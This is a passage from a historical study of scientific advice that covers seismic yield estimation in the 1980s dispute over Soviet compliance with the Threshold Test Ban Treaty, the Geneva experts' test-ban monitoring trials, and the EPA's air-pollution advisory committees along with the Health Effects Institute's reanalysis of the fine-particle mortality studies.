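The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976. The US Senate did not approve it for many years, but both countries said they would respect the limit. Seismologists could detect explosions of that size, but now they had to estimate the yield accurately enough to tell 140 kilotons from 200.

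To estimate the yield, meaning the energy released, they used a formula of this kind:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield in kilotons)

The constant *b* describes how fast magnitude rises with yield, and *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at the site. Seismologists find both by plotting explosions of known yield. In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts knew the yields of US tests and some French tests, but hardly any Soviet ones.

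Khalturin and colleagues give values that researchers later accepted for hard rock at the two main test sites. For Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, *a* is 4.45 and *b* is 0.75. For Nevada, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81. Suppose a Soviet test has a body-wave magnitude of 6.1. With the Kazakhstan values, (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, so the yield is 10<sup>2.2</sup>, or about 160 kilotons. With the Nevada values, the yield is 10<sup>2.69</sup>, or about 490 kilotons.

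The same wave could thus come from a test very close to the limit or from one more than three times as large. There was also more than one Nevada curve. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives one with constants of 3.87 and 0.86, which would make the yield about 390 kilotons. That is a hundred kilotons lower, but would still be a flagrant violation.

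The difference between the sites comes from the rock deep beneath them. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle, the layer under the Earth's crust, is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold, solid rock that lets them through with little loss. Evidence for this explanation included the flow of heat from the ground and the speed of waves under the western United States. Seismologists also checked it against surface waves, which largely bypass the hot zone. Relative to surface waves, P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker than those from the Soviet site.

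An early hint of this came in 1960, when Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported a signal equal to that of a five-kiloton explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept the claim because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet statement understandable given what seismologists now know about the two regions. Latter's complaint about the missing details was fair, but Soviet secrecy and American suspicion had delayed a useful discovery.

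### The charges of cheating

When US officials applied the Nevada curve to Soviet tests, they subtracted a correction for the geology, and the dispute was about the size of that correction. Government advisory panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. The constants in the official formula were classified, so outside scientists could not check the calculation directly.

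The Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Supporters of the charge had two main arguments. The first was that several Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than US tests of 150 kilotons. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the signing, so if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit at first, it must have exceeded it later.

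Academic seismologists and some government scientists answered that the first argument depended on too small a correction. Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey and Gerald Marsh of Argonne, a national laboratory, wrote in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Physics Today, 1987) that a failure to account properly for geology had produced incorrect claims of cheating. Sykes and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 with a correction of 0.35. Their estimates from P waves ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface-wave data where available lowered the average to 150.

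The agreement between these two averages is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sykes and colleagues had chosen the correction to make the P waves consistent with the surface waves. Surface-wave estimates can also be wrong, because an explosion can release strain already stored in the rock, which adds an earthquake-like signal. To reduce this problem, one analysis calibrated on explosions that had released little strain, and it again found that the largest tests were close to 150 kilotons.

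The pattern of testing was also evidence against the charge. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, and about as many American tests appeared to exceed it by the same method. Measurement error would produce this result if both countries tested up to 150 kilotons. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. Milo Nordyke, who led Livermore's verification program, reported this to the Senate in February 1987.

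The argument from the rise in yields depended on a guess about Soviet plans, because seismic records could show how large the yields were but not why they had risen. Critics pointed out that testing at the site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

Seismologists disagreed more seriously about a complete ban. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor one even if a country went to extreme lengths to evade it. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a more cautious paper from Livermore, held that no network could be guaranteed to identify every explosion and treated the acceptable level of risk as a political and military judgment. The disagreement was partly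 technical. Experts' estimates of the smallest test they could reliably monitor, even with stations inside the Soviet Union, ranged from one to ten kilotons, depending on what they expected from high-frequency recordings and which inspections they thought a treaty could secure.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

In early 1987 a Defense Department official told senators that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. This made cheating sound easy. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower. The chance that three such tests in a row would all be measured that low was about one in 64,000.

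The calculation holds for random errors, which vary from one test to the next. A government planning to cheat cannot know in advance whether the error will hide its test or make it look bigger. A systematic error, such as a wrong correction for geology, is more dangerous because it shifts every estimate the same way. A government that knew about it could exploit it. But scientists can remove most of this error by measuring a few explosions of known yield at the site.

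Officials had also raised the accuracy they required. When the treaty was negotiated in 1974, they considered a factor of two adequate. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for a system called CORRTEX. In this method, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed that the administration had picked the new standard because CORRTEX could meet it.

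Seismologists could calculate the uncertainty, but whether a factor of 1.3 or 2 was good enough depended on how much harm a slightly oversized test could do and how valuable the treaty was. The administration was doing boundary work when it presented its standard as a technical requirement, which let it treat a political objection to the treaty as a defect in the science.

### Stations in Kazakhstan and a joint experiment

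On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group with no authority to negotiate a treaty, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. American and Soviet scientists would run the stations together and make the data public. The agreement broke part of the deadlock, because foreign instruments on Soviet soil had been one of the hardest issues since 1958.

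In September 1987 the partners set off chemical charges of roughly 10 and 20 tons in Kazakhstan. The stations, 200 to 650 kilometers away, clearly recorded the seismic waves, including the high frequencies that decoupling muffles least. The results strengthened the evidence that waves travel well through the region's cold rock. They could not settle the dispute about past nuclear tests, because seismologists needed a large nuclear explosion of independently measured size to do that.

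The Office of Technology Assessment published its report in May 1988. Its advisory panel included Sykes, scientists from three weapons laboratories and a former director of the CIA. The office found the Soviet record consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. It also concluded that seismologists could already reduce their uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 by combining several kinds of wave, and could match the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX after calibrating the Soviet site. The report gave Congress an account of the evidence independent of the administration, but it still relied on indirect estimates of the correction.

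The two governments had already agreed to a calibration, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side brought its equipment to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion. The explosions took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both sides used cables near the bomb as well as seismographs, so for the first time American scientists had their own close-range measurement of a Soviet test to compare with its seismic signal. A later estimate from P waves put the Soviet explosion at 112 kilotons. By the two formulas above, the Nevada curve would have given more than 350 kilotons for a test of that size in Kazakhstan.

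One explosion could not calibrate every part of the site, but it strongly supported the larger correction. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia announced the yields of some earlier tests. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that carefully recalculated magnitudes fit those figures remarkably well.

The seismologists were right about the geology, but they did not get the simpler form of monitoring that many of them preferred. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that cables near the bomb would be unnecessary once scientists had used them to calibrate the site. The verification protocol signed by the two governments in June 1990 still allowed each side to take cable measurements at the other's larger tests, alongside seismic monitoring. With these rights secured, the Senate approved the treaty, which came into force in December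 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

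## The Group of Scientific Experts and the design of a monitoring network, 1976 to 1996

While the United States and the Soviet Union argued about the 150-kiloton limit, seismologists from both countries and 25 others were meeting in Geneva to design a network that could monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. The meetings began in 1976, but governments did not conclude a treaty banning all tests until 1996. The treaty's seismic network followed the design that the group had developed and tested.

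### A mandate to design but not to judge

The multilateral disarmament forum in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, had held occasional meetings of test-ban experts for years. Console, an Italian seismologist who attended the last of them in July 1973, recounts that two young Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, came away convinced that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a continuing group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed this to the forum in 1976, and the forum created the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22.

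Governments appointed the group's members, who elected their own chairman and adopted their reports by consensus. The forum asked them to specify a worldwide network of existing and planned seismic stations, the links to carry its data, and the centers to process that data, but not to judge whether the network would be good enough for a treaty. Basham's confidential account for the Canadian government, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), noted that even using the data to verify a ban was outside the group's terms of reference.

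The plan kept to the same limit. As Ringdal (1987), in *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, explained, the data centers would calculate the time, place, depth and size of each event. They would also pass on measurements that help tell explosions from earthquakes, but "without interpretation". Each government would decide for itself whether somebody had tested a bomb. (Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was the group's scientific secretary.)

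This was boundary work, and it let Soviet and American experts cooperate for two decades because no one could use their work to accuse either side. It also made their work less relevant to officials, who mainly wanted to know whether a given event was a bomb. The group's full name included the words "detect and identify seismic events", but in 1991 the group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed identification, although the topic was of "crucial importance" to governments (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

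Politics still affected the technical work. The Soviet delegation insisted on more than one international data center, including one in the Soviet Union. Several delegates replied that one was scientifically sufficient, and the Dutch delegate argued that any others were a political requirement and not the group's concern. The agreed draft presented the political concession as an engineering precaution, proposing more than one center in order to "achieve a reliability acceptable to all".

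The group also left out topics that might cause trouble. Basham reported that after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete test ban in 1977, the Swedish delegates decided not to press anything controversial. A section on the differences between the American and Soviet test sites was cut from their draft appendix on estimating yields. Those differences were central to the cheating dispute of the 1980s.

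### The trial of 1984: measurements only

The group's first report, in March 1978, recommended a network of more than 50 stations and a full trial. Norway had wanted to start planning the trial at once and get results by the end of that year, while the Soviet experts had proposed holding it after a test ban came into force. A *Nature* editorial of April 1978, reprinted in NORSAR's *Work of the Seismological Expert Group Established by the United Nations* (1978), suggested that the Soviet government wanted to wait because it would regard routine data from its stations, which might record its own weapons tests, as state secrets. Informal exchanges of data already stopped on the days of Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had let the group use five of its stations in calculations, but France and China had not taken part in the group.

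The trial finally ran from October 15 to December 14, 1984, under the name GSETT-1. Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986) describe how it worked in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. Analysts measured each signal's arrival time, size and other features, and their national center sent the measurements in a short coded message over the network that weather services use to exchange observations. Centers in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm combined the messages to locate events and sent lists of the events back to all participants. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries contributed.

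The trial covered less of the world than these totals suggest. Romney and colleagues list only one station for the Soviet Union, and the American center handled reports from Kenya, Pakistan, Thailand, Zimbabwe and several other countries for at least part of the trial. Earlier that year, the group had warned in a report published by the Conference on Disarmament (1984) that most good stations were still in the northern hemisphere and that taking the measurements could heavily burden participants.

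Sending only measurements suited the slow links of the time but limited what the centers could do. A center that received only an arrival time and an amplitude couldn't check whether the analyst had read the record correctly, or search the record for a weak signal the analyst had missed. Both tasks required the waveform, the full trace of the ground's motion. In the original plan, stations would supply waveforms only on request, for events of special interest. In August 1986, three months after the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to admit American seismologists to Kazakhstan, the Soviet government proposed exchanging waveforms. The following year the group agreed to include them in its next trial.

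### The trial of 1991: waveforms and four data centers

The group prepared for GSETT-2 in stages, including a week-long rehearsal with 24 countries in late 1990. The main trial began on April 22, 1991, and collected data from 60 stations in 34 countries for 42 days. National centers sent more than 80,000 waveform segments. Centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analyzed the data and compared their results every day to produce a joint bulletin.

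The waveforms improved the estimates, especially of depth, and analysts at the centers found several hundred signals in them that the stations had not reported. But about a fifth of the signal reports arrived after the deadline, and analysts could match fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. The final bulletins, due within seven days, were usually a day or two late and in a few cases more than two weeks late.

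The four centers also disagreed, and only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all of them. Most larger earthquakes occur along the edges of the Earth's plates, but the calculated positions were scattered around those edges, a sign that many of them were wrong. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts and rock bursts there, while coverage of Africa and South America stayed thin.

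The group chose a single center for its next trial. The 1991 trial had given it a good reason to do so, since four teams had worked on the same data and then had to reconcile their answers. But several delegates had said in 1977 that one center would be enough, and the Soviet Union, which had insisted on more than one, dissolved in December 1991. It is hard to say how much the trial and the Soviet Union's end each contributed to the change.

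### The trial of 1995: a working prototype

GSETT-3 began full operation on January 1, 1995, a year after negotiations on the treaty had opened. The new design divided the stations into two classes. About 50 primary stations would send data continuously to the center in Arlington, Virginia, which would search the data for events. Another 100 to 150 auxiliary stations would supply recordings on request, mainly to help locate events that the primary stations had detected. The center processed the data by computer, and analysts then corrected the results for a daily bulletin.

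Ringdal reviewed the first year in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). By then 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, and the system was designed to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic network. In regions with enough stations, it detected events about as well as theory had predicted, which made the predictions for other regions more believable but could not confirm them.

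Other results were less encouraging. The plan of August 1994 had called for 58 primary stations, and recruiting countries took much longer than the group expected. Many joined only after another country gave them money or technical help. The center often could not locate events to within an area of 1,000 square kilometers, as the group wanted, because seismologists had not yet measured how local rock speeds up or slows down the waves traveling to each station. The system also needed backup equipment to reach the required 99 percent reliability, and better ways to prove that nobody had tampered with the data.

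NORSAR also concluded that evaluation worked best when the evaluators knew the system well but did not run it. In its final report, published as the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), the group recommended that independent experts from outside the future data center regularly review its methods and products.

### From the trial to the treaty

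In September 1995 the treaty's negotiators asked the group for technical material to help them agree on a list of auxiliary stations, according to NORSAR (1995). They dropped many of the trial's auxiliary stations in North America, Europe and Australia, which had taken part because they were available, and chose others to cover the continents more evenly. By August 1996, 32 of the treaty's 50 primary stations were running in the trial, but only 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations were.

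The treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996. The prototype center operated until February 2000, while a permanent one was being set up in Vienna. Console reports that the prototype's software was moved there in stages until early 2002. Many members of the group became staff of the new organization or national delegates to it.

The group's mandate covered only seismic events. In the 1990s the treaty's negotiators added three other kinds of monitoring, without a series of worldwide trials like the group's. One network collects radioactive particles and gases from the air, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Another records infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and a third detects explosions under water. The group's data center could take in the new measurements with little change to its design, and by the end of the decade it was receiving data from more than 200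 facilities of all four kinds.

### Did the technical work run ahead of the politics?

According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that scientists can prepare for verification before negotiations start, and even before governments have promised to negotiate. (VERTIC is a London organization that works on checking compliance with treaties.) In his view, the link to the Conference on Disarmament gave governments a formal reason to invest in stations and tests as well as to send experts to meetings, and the long mandate kept the work consistent.

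Three nuclear powers began negotiating a nuclear test ban within about a year of the group's first meeting. By the time those talks stopped in 1980, they had agreed on an exchange of seismic data and, in principle, on inspections. Basham's account of the Swedish appendix shows that the experts watched the talks closely and adjusted their drafts. This evidence qualifies VERTIC's further claims that there was "little or no political appetite" for a treaty when the group began and that the group's research was unconnected to political negotiations.

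The group could make progress without waiting for political agreement when a task required no concession from any government. Its members agreed on message formats, measuring procedures and the duties of a data center while their governments were barely speaking. But they could not obtain more than one Soviet station for the 1984 trial, and they did not try a network with only one data center until after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

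A more skeptical reading is that the group gave governments a substitute for negotiation. A government that did not want to stop testing could send a seismologist to Geneva and say it was working on the problem. The forum's conduct partly supports this reading. In 1982 it set up a working group on a test ban, but only to discuss specific issues "in the first instance", according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1982). In 1984 it was negotiating on chemical weapons but could not agree on a mandate for a committee even to consider a test ban, though the seismologists held their first worldwide trial that autumn.

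Further study could also go on indefinitely, because technical results alone could not determine when governments should stop. Ringdal estimated in 1987 that the proposed network would detect events down to about magnitude 4 in much of the northern hemisphere, roughly equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock. Some experts wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a test of that size, while others thought 30 percent would deter cheating. Ringdal wrote that deciding how much capability was necessary was "clearly not a seismological problem".

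This does not show that the group delayed a treaty. The three powers negotiated from 1977 to 1980, while the group was meeting, and agreed on much of the verification before it had finished its studies. Governments that opposed a ban in the 1980s had other arguments, including the charges of Soviet cheating. The group may have made their refusal look better, but they would probably have refused without it.

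The end of the Cold War was almost certainly necessary for the treaty, and even excellent seismology could not have replaced it. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how Russia, France and the United States suspended their tests before the Conference agreed to negotiate. But the end of the Cold War may not be the only reason the group succeeded. The negotiators took less than three years from their first session in January 1994 to the signing, and for most of that time they could watch a working version of the seismic network.

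The best evidence against giving the group too much credit is that the other three technologies entered the treaty without twenty years of preparation. Negotiators might therefore have accepted an untested seismic network as well. But they would have had less reason to trust its predicted performance, and the newer networks would have had no tested data center to join. The group probably did more to improve the monitoring and speed up its construction than to bring about the decision to ban tests.

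### Proposals to copy the model for nuclear disarmament

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 175 to 0 for a resolution on verifying nuclear disarmament. Verification would include checking that a country had dismantled its warheads. VERTIC proposed a new group of scientific experts for this purpose, to begin in the early 2020s. It discussed the idea with 33 researchers, diplomats and officials at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in April 2017. Participants wanted members from countries with and without nuclear weapons. They also wanted a mandate from the General Assembly, which they thought would give the group more legitimacy and perhaps long-term funding.

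They also saw that the task would be harder to define. The seismologists of 1976 knew they were looking for nuclear tests, whatever a future treaty might say. Experts on disarmament would first have to settle whether they were checking the dismantling of warheads, the disposal of the nuclear material or the accounts of what remained, and whether one country, two or many were disarming. Secrecy would also be a greater obstacle. Seismic waves from a Soviet test reached Norway without Soviet permission, but an inspector needs the owner's permission to examine a warhead, and the owner has good reason to hide the design.

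## Air-pollution science: a statutory committee and a jointly funded institute, 1977 to 2000

Unlike the seismologists in Geneva, who could leave the final judgment to each government, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to make its own judgments about air pollution and defend them in court against companies with their own experts. By the late 1970s, the agency and the vehicle industry distrusted each other's evidence on health. Congress passed two laws in 1977 that gave outside scientists a formal role in the agency's decisions. In 1980 the EPA and the vehicle makers set up a research institute that they would fund jointly and neither would control.

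### Two committees required by law

In 1974 the EPA set up the Science Advisory Board, an advisory committee of outside experts that reviews the science behind the agency's decisions but does not make them. Congress gave the board a basis in law in November 1977. It must have at least nine members with the training and experience to judge the matters before it. When the EPA sends a proposed standard or regulation to another federal agency for formal review, it must also send the board the proposal and the scientific information behind it. The board may then advise on whether the science is adequate, but it does not have to.

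The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee has a narrower task and a stronger legal position. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants such as ozone, lead and particulate matter (tiny solid or liquid particles in the air). Amendments passed in August 1977 require the EPA's administrator to appoint the committee's seven members, who review these limits every five years and recommend any changes. The members must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state air pollution control agencies.

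The committee's seven members could not cover epidemiology, toxicology, atmospheric chemistry and statistics for every pollutant, so the EPA usually added a panel of specialists for each review. The Act calls the committee independent, but the head of the agency it reviews chooses its members, and later administrators dismissed whole committees.

### From studies to a legal limit

A national limit must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets one. Companies that find a limit too expensive have no legal argument against it on that ground, so they have a strong reason to attack the health science.

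The EPA's scientists begin a review by writing a science assessment, which gathers the published studies and judges how strongly they show that the pollutant causes each kind of harm. The committee discusses drafts in public and sends written criticism, and the scientists revise. Agency staff then write a policy assessment, which turns the evidence into options. For particles, they have to propose which sizes to count, over what period to average the readings, and what concentration to allow. They also estimate how much illness would remain under each option. (In the 1990s the EPA called these two documents the criteria document and the staff paper.)

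After reviewing the policy assessment, the committee writes to the administrator about whether the existing limit is adequate and what range would be better. The administrator then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and makes the final decision. The proposal must set out the committee's relevant recommendations and explain any important differences from them.

The committee's advice leaves the administrator more freedom when its members disagree. In 1996 a panel of 21, chaired by George Wolff of General Motors, reviewed the case for the first limit on fine particles, which are smaller than 2.5 micrometers and can travel deep into the lungs. Nineteen members supported a limit but disagreed on how strict it should be. In July 1997 the EPA set the limit at 15 micrograms per cubic meter as an annual average and 65 for a single day.

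Federal judges ask whether such a decision is arbitrary, and they usually defer to the agency on technical questions. The committee's letter makes deferring harder, because Congress created the committee for this purpose and the administrator must by law respond to its advice. Judges can check whether the administrator's explanation addresses the committee's reasons without deciding for themselves what soot does to the heart.

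In 2009 a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's annual limit for fine particles because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms was enough when the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In 2013 the same court upheld an ozone limit that was looser than the committee had unanimously advised. It did so because the committee had not made clear whether its figure followed from the science or from its own view of how much safety was adequate, which is for the administrator to decide. How much the advice counted in court thus depended partly on the distinction between science and policy, which Sheila Jasanoff had studied in these same committees.

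### An institute with two paymasters

Neither committee could do much about weak or disputed studies, because both reviewed research that others had done. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) traces the Health Effects Institute to another part of the 1977 amendments, which required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the companies and the EPA were poor, and the result was "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. The agency's administrator and the companies' chief executives began looking for an alternative in 1978, and the institute opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal, was its first chairman and held the post until 2001.

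The EPA and the vehicle makers were each to pay half of the core budget. Both must agree on the members of the institute's board, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), sponsors may suggest research topics, but a research committee sets the priorities, invites proposals, recommends the best for funding and monitors the work.

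A review committee that had no part in choosing the studies evaluates them once they are finished, because scientists who choose a project and supervise it for several years may want it to succeed. The investigators must report all their analyses, including those that found nothing. Outside reviewers comment, the review committee asks for revisions, and the institute publishes the study with the committee's commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Independent auditors also check the records of studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation.

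The institute does not recommend policies. Greenbaum, who was its president, explained that the board feared people would read later findings as support for a position the institute had already taken. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, by contrast, is legally required to recommend limits. Without recommendations, the institute's work is less immediately useful to an administrator who needs a number, but sponsors who disagree about the number can keep paying for the same research.

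### Why industry wanted the Harvard data

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues published *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, known as the Harvard Six Cities study. They had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times that in the least polluted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.47. A 1995 study covered 552,138 adult volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society. The corresponding ratio of death rates was 1.17 between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities with data on fine particles.

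Both teams used a statistical model in which each additional microgram of pollution multiplies the risk of death by the same factor:

relative risk = *e*<sup>*b* × difference in pollution</sup>

The cities in the Harvard study differed by up to 18.6 micrograms per cubic meter, so *b* is ln(1.26) / 18.6, or about 0.0124. The Cancer Society's cities differed by up to 24.5 micrograms, which makes *b* about 0.0064. For an increase of 10 micrograms, the Harvard result implies about 13 percent more deaths and the Cancer Society result about 7 percent. These increases are modest compared with the effect of smoking, but nearly everyone in a city is exposed to its air pollution.

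A small relative risk is also easier to explain away. Critics argued that people in dirtier cities might smoke more or exercise less than the models allowed for. They also pointed out that the researchers had only one to nine years of pollution readings, although the harm might have built up over decades. Another weakness of the Harvard study was that its thousands of participants lived in only six cities, which left only six levels of pollution to compare.

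The EPA based its 1997 limit partly on the two studies. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed for the original data. Some argued that the public should have access to any data gathered with federal money. Opponents replied that the participants had been promised confidentiality and that the researchers had rights in their own work.

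In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the institute to organize an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later made the same request. This way, Harvard could let outsiders test its work without giving medical records to its opponents.

### The audit and reanalysis

The institute appointed a panel of nine scientists to oversee the project, excluding anyone affiliated with the two studies. Two panel members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published objections to this line of research. An advisory board with members from Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers, the American Lung Association and the EPA commented on the plan. Both sides could therefore raise objections before anyone knew the results, which gave the project more legitimacy than a review by supporters of the studies would have had.

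Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel looked for conflicts of interest, including advocacy on the particle limit, close collaboration with the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's science assessment. It chose a mainly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An agreement signed in March 1998 gave the team access to the original data in a secure computing facility and required it to return or dispose of its copies afterward.

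Auditors first drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. They found that a programming error in the Harvard files had cut short the recorded follow-up of some participants, which removed about 1 percent of the total observation time. The losses were greatest in two of the cleaner cities. The Cancer Society's files had a larger gap, since programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women. Correcting the errors did not materially change either study's results.

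The auditors could not check everything. Harvard's original database of air measurements no longer existed, so they worked from a reconstructed file and inferred some of the rules for discarding readings. The Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them, and no raw air data were available for its study. Krewski's team built a new set of pollution figures from historical records and got essentially the same results.

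The team then repeated the original calculations:

| | Harvard Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic meter) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original relative risk of death | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

The matching numbers showed that the original researchers had calculated correctly, but not that their model was sound, so the team changed the model in many ways. Adding physical activity, marital status and other personal characteristics made little difference. When the team let pollution in the Harvard model decline over time, as it had in reality, the association with deaths weakened substantially but remained statistically significant. The association was generally stronger among people who had not finished high school.

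The most serious challenge was that neighboring cities often share weather, industries and ways of life as well as dirty air, so treating them as unrelated in a model can make a regional difference look like an effect of pollution. The team adjusted for this in several ways in the Cancer Society data, and every adjustment reduced the estimated effect. Including sulfur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal and oil, also reduced it. The institute's reviewers cautioned that the geographic adjustment might have removed some of the real effect, because fine particles spread across regions.

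### What the reanalysis settled

After July 2000, it was hard to argue that the association came from careless data or one convenient choice of model. But Krewski's team could not say how much of the harm came from fine particles rather than sulfur dioxide or other parts of the mixture. It also found mixed evidence on whether risk rises in a straight line with pollution, which affects how strict a limit should be. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths.

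Repeating an analysis on the same people also cannot show whether the result holds for others. Testing that required new data and longer follow-up. The institute later supported an extension of the Cancer Society study to 18 years of follow-up. Its largest analysis covered about 500,000 people in 116 cities, according to DieselNet.

The project's results appeared three years after the EPA issued its limit, too late for the decision that had prompted the project. The institute aimed instead to inform the next review, then due in 2002. If the reanalysis had overturned the studies, states and companies would already have spent three years preparing to meet a limit with much weaker support.

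The dispute about access also continued, because the people who had demanded the data still could not examine them. In 1998 Congress opened some federally funded research data to freedom-of-information requests. Two decades later, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt revived the complaint about "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that a newer Harvard-affiliated study supported the main conclusion with records from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Other researchers can apply to use those records, so critics of the study need less cooperation from its authors.

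### Doubts about industry money

People who distrust the institute's funding can point to medicine, where drug trials paid for by manufacturers favor the product more often than other trials do. Vehicle makers help approve the institute's board, suggest topics and decide every five years whether to renew their support. A sponsor that could steer research toward harmless questions might not need to change any result. Companies can also gain from a call for more research, because it gives them a reason to ask regulators to postpone a limit.

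The institute replies that balanced funding, separate committees and full publication protect its findings. Its record gives this some support. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2024* describes a study from the late 1980s that found possible harm from carbon monoxide at levels below the legal limit of the time, an unwelcome result for carmakers. It also describes studies of low-level pollution that informed the EPA's 2024 decision to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms. The 2000 reanalysis is better evidence, because industry had openly challenged the original studies and the institute published the audit in detail.

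These examples show that sponsors did not prevent unwelcome findings, but they are weaker evidence about which questions went unstudied. The research committee makes the final choice of topics, but within a program that the sponsors must be willing to renew. The EPA's half of the money raises a similar concern because the agency has its own limits to defend. Equal funding was meant to keep either sponsor from dominating.

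The funding is no longer equal. In the year to June 2023, the EPA gave $6.0 million in grants for the air-pollution program and industry contributed $5.3 million. By the year to June 2025, according to the Health Effects Institute's latest annual report, the EPA's grants had fallen to $2.2 million, while industry contributions had barely changed. The EPA also paid $5.1 million that year for research on the effects of energy production, so its total payments still exceeded industry's. But that money supports a separate program, which oil and gas companies also help to fund.

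The institute spent more than it received in each of the last two reported years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. The EPA still supports the air-pollution part of the institute's 2025–2030 plan through a federal award listed by HigherGov. But if the agency's grants stay near their 2025 level, the institute will no longer be able to answer doubts about industry money by pointing to an equal contribution from the government.

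## What science studies concluded about expert bodies, 1983 to 2018

The appeals court that upheld the EPA's ozone limit in 2013 relied on a division of labor in which experts establish the facts and officials decide what to do about them. By then, scholars of science had spent thirty years debating whether experts and officials work that way. Many came to doubt it, and some developed a theory of organizations that work without a clear division between these roles.

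### The case for separating facts from values

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is an influential statement of the older view. Congress ordered the study after critics challenged federal decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances. The 14 committee members, who came from universities, companies, a trade union and elsewhere, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, scientists estimate how much harm a substance causes. In risk management, officials choose a response, considering the law, costs and public concerns.

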